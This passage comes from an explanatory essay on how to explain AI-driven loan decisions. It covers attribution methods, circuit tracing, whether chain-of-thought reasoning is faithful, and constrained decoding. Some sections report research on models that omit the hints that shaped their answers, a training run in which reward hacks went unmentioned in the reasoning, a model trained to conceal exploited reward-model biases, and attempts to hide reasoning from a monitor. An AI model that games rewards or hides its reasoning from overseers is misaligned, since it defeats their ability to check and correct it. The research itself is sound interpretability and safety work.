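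The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) sets out the four conditions that only this method meets. The values add up to the whole difference, an input that never changes the output gets zero, inputs with equal effects get equal values, and if two scores are added together, their values add up too. On the original scorecard, the method would return the points the applicant lost, because the effect of one input there doesn't depend on the others.

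### What the three values leave open

The lender can reasonably use the values to order the reasons in its notice, with debts first and the missed payment second. But the applicant can't use them to work out what would get her a loan. The table shows that with low debts and nothing else changed, the prediction would be 10%, and the lender would approve her. Subtracting the 10 points for debts from 24% instead gives 14%, which suggests that she would still be refused.

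The values also depend on the reference applicant. For scoring systems, the CFPB's commentary accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the reference applicant had also missed one payment but still passed, with a prediction of 8%. The refused applicant's debts would then get 13 points, her time in the job 3 and the missed payment 0, so the notice would no longer mention the missed payment, even though both calculations are correct.

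*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) warns that the inputs with the highest values may be ones the applicant can't change, which leaves her with "reasons without recourse". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that a class of methods including SHAP, the usual software for estimating Shapley values, can do no better than guessing when used to show people what to change. SHAP's results can also change when the lender updates its model, which *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes as a compliance risk.

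### The same method on a customer's file

Suppose a language model reads the applicant's 40-sentence file of account history, letters and phone notes, then writes a 300-word assessment. Before the lender can calculate how much each input affected the assessment, it has to decide what counts as an input, what replaces an input it removes, and which number represents the assessment.

The inputs could be words, sentences or whole documents. If the account history, a letter and a phone note all mention the missed payment, removing any one mention changes little, because the other two remain. A method that removes one sentence at a time might therefore rate all three as unimportant. Shapley values would divide the missed payment's importance among the three sentences, and each might rank below a minor fact that appears once. The lender could treat the three sentences as one input, but only if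 someone notices that they report the same fact.

**Replacements.** In the default model, the reference applicant's debts replace the real ones. Chen and Guo do something similar with text. They use FinBERT, a small language model that scores how positive a financial statement is from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter" scored about 0.94, and their neutral version, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. They attributed 0.95 of the difference to the word "strong". A neutral replacement for "She missed a payment in March" is harder to find. Deleting the sentence could make the record look incomplete, while "She has never missed a payment" would count in her favour.

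Removing text can also fail as a test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that language models may still predict a text's sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses it, because they can rely on what they learned in training. The unnatural gaps left in the text can themselves affect the answer.

The Shapley formula subtracts one output from another, so it needs each output to be a number rather than a paragraph. One option is to use the probability of the original text. But if the assessment has 400 tokens with an average probability of about 0.8, the whole text has a probability of roughly 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁹. That number would fall if the model wrote "heavily indebted" instead of "has high debts", although the judgement would be the same. Another option is a similarity score between the old and new texts, but two assessments can be nearly identical even if only one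 recommends the loan.

An exact calculation is also difficult because it needs 2ⁿ model runs for n inputs, one for every combination. That is 8 runs for three inputs, about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40 sentences. Software therefore usually samples some of the orders. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used about 440 model calls per applicant to explain how small language models predicted loan repayment from 21 listed details.

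Those models returned a probability, so the researchers didn't have to turn text into a number. They could also compare the results with those of LightGBM, a decision-tree model. On average, only 60% of the details moved the predicted chance of repayment in the same direction in both kinds of model. A lender that switches from one to the other therefore can't reuse its old reasons for refusing loans.

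### Explaining the word "decline"

The lender can get a single number from the model by having it start its assessment with "approve" or "decline". The lender prepares eight versions of the file, using the mixtures of facts in the table, and reads the probability of "decline" for each. If that probability is 5% with the reference applicant's facts and 85% with the real ones, the formula divides the 80 points among the three facts as before. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the lender can estimate them by running each version many times and counting how often the model declines.

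This is harder if the recommendation comes last, because it then depends on what the model has already written, such as "Her debts are high for her income", as well as on the file. If the lender keeps that text and changes only the debts in the file, the probability of "decline" may barely change. If the lender has the model write a new assessment for each version of the file, the results vary between runs and the lender has to average them. New assessments are still better for a refusal notice, because they include the effect that debts have through the model's own sentences.

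Nguyen measured how much of the attribution went to a model's own words when a small open model gave short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's earlier words received 29%, the question received 25%, and most of the rest went to formatting markers. Concluding from this that the question hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". Excluding the model's own words changed nearly half of the five highest-ranked pieces of the prompt.

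An explanation can also change with the scale used to measure the model's output. A token's probability, the logarithm of that probability and the raw score behind it all measure how strongly the model favours the token. When Nguyen explained each of the three, any two of the resulting lists of the five most influential inputs shared only 43% to 60% of their entries. These figures come from one attribution method, Integrated Gradients, and other methods may be less sensitive to the choice of scale.

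As with the hiring assessments, explaining why the model chose one word doesn't explain its other remarks, such as "seemed evasive on the phone", which may influence the loan officer more.

### A method for whole texts

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that attributes a whole generated text to parts of the input. It divides the input into sentences, deletes one or a few at a time and measures how much the output changes. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process. This typically takes five or ten runs of the model per part, so a 40-sentence file would need 200 to 400 runs for the first round.

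The researchers tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a short passage. They deleted the parts each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. A higher score means the method found more influential text. The table compares one version of MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing method based on Shapley values.

| Task | Model | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
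|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Questions, SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 38.5 |

MExGen scored higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and task tested, and it also beat the models' own rankings of their input. Deleting one part of the input at a time did almost as well.

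This is good evidence that MExGen finds influential text. But the test favours methods like MExGen, because both the test and MExGen delete text and measure the change. The tasks are also easier to explain than a credit assessment, since a summary should stay close to its source, while an assessment is partly a judgement that may rest on what the model learned in training.

The choice of number still affected the result. Rankings based on the probability of the original text had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on comparisons between texts. When 88 machine learning practitioners saw both kinds, 57% thought a text comparison explained the model better and 35% chose the probability, but they were judging how convincing the explanations looked. In the automated tests, rankings based on the probability held up well whichever number the researchers used to check them.

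*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid the repeated runs. A separate small model learns which sentences in a prompt tend to go with which sentences in the answer, and can then explain an answer without querying the language model again. The paper describes the method as observational, not causal, so it could match a sentence about debts in the file to one about debts in the assessment even if the debts had little to do with the refusal.

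### Changing one fact

The lender could instead change a fact in the file and compare the model's recommendations. It might run the original file 200 times, then lower the applicant's debts from 45% of income to 25% everywhere they appear and run it another 200 times. If the model recommends refusal in 170 runs with the real debts and 60 with the lower ones, the refusal rate falls from 85% to 30%, a drop of 55 percentage points with a margin of error of about 8 points.

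The repeats are necessary because some apparent effects are only random variation. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed details in medical cases and compared the resulting shifts in a model's advice with the shifts between repeated runs of the same prompt. The changes had a larger effect in 14 of 24 tests. Even a real shift may not be due to the meaning of the change, because models can react to any new wording. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) therefore compared each deliberate change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length.

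*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require the lender to reduce each answer to one word. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then tests whether the answers to two prompts differ overall. This could detect that lower debts change the tone of the assessments, but a person would still have to read them to find out how the tone changed.

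A refused applicant can understand the result of changing a fact more easily than a list of attributions. This approach is also close to what the Court of Justice suggested. But the lender must guess which facts to change, while MExGen can rank every sentence in the file with about the same number of runs. It makes sense to use attribution to find likely reasons, then check those reasons by changing the relevant facts.

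Changing one fact at a time can miss a real reason for a refusal when either of two facts alone is enough to cause it, as with the public-housing family that Arunkumar V described. The lender then has to test both facts together. There may also be no full explanation. If the model recommends refusal in 55% of runs on the same file, the facts explain why the applicant was at risk of refusal, but chance determined which answer she got.

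### Reasons or a mechanism

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, explains that US law entitles a refused applicant to be told the main factors behind the decision, but not how every factor combined. A human loan officer couldn't describe that either, since she may not know how much her view of the economy affected her decision. The post concludes that in most cases generative AI can already meet the standard people expect of human decision-makers.

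The CFPB's commentary supports the first part of this argument, because it doesn't require lenders to say how or why a factor counted. The conclusion is weaker, because Debevoise supposes in one example that an AI résumé scorer "could tell you the two factors that weighed most heavily", and identifying those factors is the main difficulty with a language model. Debevoise accepts in the same post that a model asked for its reasons will almost certainly give an inaccurate answer.

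*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also points out that an unfaithful notice could give an innocuous reason when the loan was actually refused because of a protected characteristic, such as race. This could happen even if no one intended to deceive the applicant. For example, if an applicant's name lowered her assessment and her debts were also high, a notice that mentioned only the debts would look normal.

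Good writing makes such errors harder to notice. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes proposals to use language models to turn Shapley values into prose for applicants, and warns that a fluent but unfounded reason can be more persuasive than the correct one. The Austrian case suggests that the stated reasons can differ from the real ones even when the decision is based on an ordinary credit score.

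A lender therefore doesn't have to disclose the mechanism, but it needs evidence of what drove the decision to know whether the reasons it gives are true. There is reason to expect more of a model than of a loan officer, because a lender can repeat a test on it hundreds of times, as in the hiring studies, and can't do that with an officer.

Having an officer make the final decision only partly solves the problem. The CFPB's commentary then requires reasons that relate to the factors the officer reviewed. An officer who reads only the model's assessment and refuses the loan because of high debts can truthfully give that reason. But if the model left out a letter confirming a pay rise, she can't mention the omission, because she never saw the letter.

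## Asking a model to explain its own answer

The easiest way to find out why a language model recommended refusing a loan is to ask it. But as with the bank's chatbot, the reply may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. Some researchers have tested such explanations by tracing the model's internal computation. Others have added something to the prompt to sway the answer, then checked whether the model mentions it.

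### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The researchers found a different process inside the model, with two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave something near 92. The other used only the last digits, because the model had memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results gave 95.

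The model could have used one method for a bare sum and another in conversation, so the researchers also traced how it produced the 95 in the conversation, and they found the same paths.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add through training that adjusted its internals until its sums came out right, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to get 95, but the model didn't use it. This mismatch does little harm with a sum, because anyone can check the answer. A borrower can't check a loan refusal in the same way, and US lenders must tell her the factors they actually considered.

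### How the tracing works

A neuron in a language model is a unit that combines numbers from earlier units into a single number and passes it on. Single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method in detail. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million "features", each inactive on most text. The researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. One feature might respond to Texas, for example, and another to numbers ending in 9.

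They then trace one output token at a time:

1. They run the prompt and add a correction wherever the substitute's results differ from the real model's. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but their size shows how much the account leaves out.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output token.
3. They discard the features that contributed little and group the rest by hand under labels such as "Texas".
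4. They change the corresponding activity in the real model and check whether its output changes as the trace predicts.

The last step matters most, because the first three describe the substitute. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

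The researchers tested the addition features on a prompt where the sum was implicit. Given a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so the last digit again comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed exactly as the trace implied, which is strong evidence that the model uses the feature.

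The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another, so it can't show why the model used one letter in a customer's file and not another. That may be what a refused borrower most needs to know. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

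Each trace explains one token, so a lender would need 400 traces to explain an assessment of 400 tokens. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which the lender doesn't have if it rents the model from a vendor.

### A reason that matched the trace

A model's explanation can also be right. In another test by Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision, explaining that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

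The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the trace showed that features for it were active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely question became whether the patient had lost her appetite. That symptom fits gallbladder disease, which the model had also represented internally as a possible diagnosis.

The model's explanation of how it answered the medical question was accurate, but its explanation of how it did the sum was false. Both were fluent and plausible, so a reader without the traces could not have told which to believe.

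### Planting a hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The explanation of 36 + 59 couldn't have affected the answer because it came afterward. A chain of thought can affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on something that isn't written there.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about which answer was correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

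Those models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of the same question, describes a similar test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That test used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user. More recently, in October 2026, Google reported that at the start of one training run, the model's reasoning mentioned 89% of the shortcuts it took. Shortcuts in training tasks differ from hints in quiz questions, so the rise from 25% to 89% doesn't establish a trend.

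A lender could run a hint test on its own files. Suppose a model recommends refusal in 80 of 200 files. The lender adds the sentence "The branch manager has a bad feeling about this one" to every file and runs them again, and the model now recommends 120 refusals. If only 10 of the 120 explanations mention the manager, the model probably left out a cause of at least 30 of the 40 extra refusals. The lender would also have to run the original files twice, to see how many recommendations change by chance.

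The test is better at exposing false explanations than at confirming true ones, because a model might mention the manager's feeling even when that feeling had no effect on its answer. Someone also has to decide whether "internal concerns about the application" counts as mentioning the feeling.

### What a planted hint does inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku used a hint in a maths problem. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't compute that cosine unaided. The user claimed to have calculated an answer of 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, giving the cosine as 0.8.

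The trace showed that the model had worked backwards. It divided the user's suggested answer, 4, by the 5 from a later step and presented the result as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its steps to reach the new one. In an easier version that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

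Without a hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of any real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

They had guessed what they would find before they looked. An auditor with 10,000 loan assessments and no suspicions would find it much harder to know where to look.

### Reasoning the model can't do without

Some researchers think the hint tests give too pessimistic a picture. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the hint may not appear in its written reasoning. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without written steps, those steps have to contain much of the work, and a reader can learn a lot from them.

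METR (2025) describes evidence for this view from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave a model a difficult science question in one subject, such as chemistry, and told it to disguise its reasoning as work on another subject, such as biology. A second model then judged whether the text contained reasoning about the real subject. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could hide its reasoning from the second model. Both needed to write out the steps to solve the problem.

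Researchers can also test how much an answer depends on the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes a study that did this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was relying on that step. Later research suggests that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

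Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For instance, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and give a sensible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis of its answer. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

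A model's reasoning can also differ from its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in open models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful than the answer. A bank's customer usually sees only the answer, so the bank should keep the reasoning for its auditor.

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because they test different things. Written reasoning is good evidence of how a model solved a hard problem, but much weaker evidence that nothing else affected the answer. An applicant's name, her age or a manager's bad feeling can change a recommendation without any written steps, and an auditor of loans or hiring most wants to find influences like these. The auditor can find them more reliably by changing a detail such as the name and running the model on the file again.

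### Training that hides the evidence

Developers could penalize a model during training for reasoning they dislike. The model can then avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour, or by behaving as before without writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

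The table shows what this would mean for 100 initial hacks, if the number of hacks rose as fast as the signs of hacking.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks would have quadrupled. A developer who counted only hacking terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

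Google compared this with a similar run that computed the penalty without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

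A bank could make the same mistake by training a model never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood in its explanations. The model's recommendations might still depend on the neighbourhood.

Anthropic researchers had earlier produced a similar effect on purpose. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the software that scores responses during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also penalized the model for mentioning these biases, and it then did not disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues could still find them by tracing. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing the features related to the biases reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. This was easier than a real audit because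 the researchers knew what they had hidden.

### Whether written reasoning will stay useful

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading models' reasoning is an imperfect but promising way to catch an intention to misbehave. They warn that developers may lose this ability and ask them to consider how their decisions affect it. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

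This weakens the case for relying on written reasoning, which depends on models needing to write out their steps to solve hard problems. As models get better at solving these problems without writing, there will be fewer problems on which the written steps must reveal how the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

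Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test didn't exist yet.

### More readable neurons

Anthropic's tracing method needed a substitute because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it packs several into each one. In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

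The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that the two share. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

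Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

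Readable neurons don't necessarily make a whole answer readable. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the Goodfire team switched off all but the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer of one model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But in a model with 40 such layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons to follow for every token.

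The number of neurons needed per token also grows with model size. inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token.

Critics of Cammarata's essay doubted that it had changed much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two technical papers, published in November after these comments, address Potts's objection better than Hilton's. They give measurements that support the hunch, but showing that a neuron can be read doesn't mean anyone has read it or connected it to a particular decision.

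A model's neurons may be useful to auditors before anyone can explain a complete answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in open models through extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they come with the model and need no further training. A bank that runs an open model could try this on its loan assessments, but one that rents a closed model would have to ask the vendor.

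## Forcing output into a fixed format

A bank that rents a closed model can limit what the model outputs, even though it can't read the model's neurons. OpenAI began offering such a limit, called Structured Outputs, in August 2024. A developer writes a schema listing the fields an answer must contain and the values each field can take, and the model's answers follow it. For a loan application, the schema might require a "decision" field containing "approve" or "decline" and a "missed payments" field containing a whole number.

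Developers wanted output in a fixed format because their software has to read it. A program that expects a number will fail if the model starts with "Sure, here is the assessment". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model followed complex schemas in JSON, a common text format for data, less than 40% of the time. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o on such schemas, the model followed them 93% of the time, which would still leave about 700 unusable answers in 10,000. OpenAI then blocked invalid tokens during generation, a technique called constrained decoding, and reached 100%.

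This feature is now standard. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a trial version in November 2025, and the general release followed in February 2026. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists 17 Claude models that support it. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* recommends the feature over the company's earlier "JSON mode", which guaranteed valid JSON but not the right fields.

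### How constrained decoding works

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. If the schema has only the decision field, the grammar allows two strings, `{"decision": "approve"}` and `{"decision": "decline"}`. The software then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, as usual.
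2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token.

Suppose the text so far is `{"decision": "` and the model gives "decline" a probability of 0.50, "approve" 0.30, "refer" 0.15 and all other tokens combined 0.05. The probabilities of the two valid tokens, "decline" and "approve", add up to 0.80. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "decline" 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and "approve" 0.30/0.80 = 0.375.

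The second step is the hardest to program, because the model's tokens don't match the grammar's symbols. One token might contain a quotation mark and half a word. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity. Software usually does much of this computation in advance. In 2024, OpenAI typically needed less than 10 seconds to process a new schema, and could then reuse the result. With this preparation, a method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) runs nearly as fast as unconstrained generation.

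The guarantee resembles the proof that the loan scorecard never passes anyone with two missed payments. It covers every answer the model can complete, including those nobody tested.

### How blocking tokens can change the answer

Suppose only the strings "aa" and "bb" are valid. The model's first token is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. After "a", the probability of a second "a" is 0.01. After "b", the probability of a second "b" is 0.9.

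| Valid string | Probability without blocking | Share of valid strings | Probability with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| bb | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

Without blocking, the model would usually write something invalid, such as "ab", but 91% of its valid strings would be "bb". With blocking, the software still allows "a" as the first token because "aa" is valid. The model therefore starts with "a" 90% of the time, and the software then forces it to add a second "a".

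Suppose a model is assessing a loan application, its most likely answer is "approval denied", and "appro" is a single token. The software permits "appro" because it could become "approve", then blocks every continuation except "ve". The output is valid JSON, but it records an approval when the model's most likely answer was a refusal.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the formula that avoids this. The right probability for the next token is proportional to

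P(token | text so far) × c

where c is the chance that the model, without any blocking, would go on to complete a valid string. In the example, c is 0.01 after a and 0.9 after b. The products are 0.009 and 0.09, which give the correct shares of 9% and 91%. Ordinary blocking in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

Park and colleagues also found the problem in a real model, Mixtral. When they prompted it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. The share ending in 1 fell to 30%, because any string that began with 0 had to become 00000. The prompt didn't mention the grammar. A developer can reduce the distortion by describing the format in the prompt, so that the model assigns most of the probability to valid answers before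 the software blocks anything.

### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correct method is to let the model write freely, discard invalid answers and try again. In the example, 9.9% of answers are valid, so each usable answer takes about ten attempts. A long or strict format can take far more.

Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, starts with ordinary blocking and learns from each answer. After producing "aa", it has recorded that only 1% of the probability after a is valid, so it cuts the weight of a from 0.9 to 0.009. The weight of b is still 0.1, so the next answer is "bb" 92% of the time. After one "bb", the weight of b falls to 0.09 and the shares are exact. Real formats have many more valid answers than this. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples to start converging. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding*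 (2024), it slows down when many different errors are possible because it has to encounter each one first.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the learning to an earlier stage. The method generates 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar and trains a small model on them to estimate c from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. Generation then took at most 1.25 times as long as with ordinary blocking, compared with up to 20 times for methods that resample on every request. The output distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than with ordinary blocking, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The developer has to repeat the training for every new grammar or language model. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the blocking switched on.

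A lender that permits only two answers can avoid these problems if its provider reveals token probabilities. It can calculate the probability of each complete answer and compare the two.

### Whether a format harms reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. They tested models on school maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects that people swap. Some of the decline came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before it had reasoned.

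Will Kurt of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. He pointed out that one of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without mentioning JSON or describing any tool. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with a fixed format than without one on all three tasks (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

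*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) broadly confirmed those results but reported a different one for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when it answered in free text and when constrained decoding enforced a schema.

| Task | Tam: free | Tam: schema | Castillo: free | Castillo: schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.6% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
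| Last letters | 83.1% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Swapped objects | 82.9% | 81.8% | 95.1% | 89.8% |

Better prompts helped in both conditions but didn't close the gap on swapped objects. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, the gap on that task grew to 27 points.

These studies mostly compared free text with output where the model was asked for a format and invalid tokens were also blocked. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on six open models. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when the software enforced a format other than JSON. Its maths accuracy fell by 59 points in XML because it filled the answer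 field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

The latest measurements are more favourable to blocking. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and required format the same and found that blocking matched or improved accuracy. In one last-letter test, six models gained 2.8 to 5.8 points when the software accepted only four-letter answers. That test suits the method because the length of the answer is known in advance.

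Nguyen and colleagues also prove that blocking can't lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the format permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same. The proof is sound, but the result is weaker than it seems because it compares blocking with a single free attempt in which any invalid answer counts as wrong. If "bb" is the correct answer in the earlier example, blocking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of the wrong answer, "aa", from 0.9% to 90%. A user who instead let the model answer freely and retried until the answer was valid would get "bb" 91% of the time.

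Other results vary. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal study that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when it had to correct its own work in a fixed structure, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.059). Overall, the harm seems to come mainly from making a model reason inside a format, and it is greatest for small or older models.

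It therefore makes sense to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request, but this roughly doubled the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do both in one request by turning on the blocking after the model produces a trigger token. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

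### What the guarantee covers

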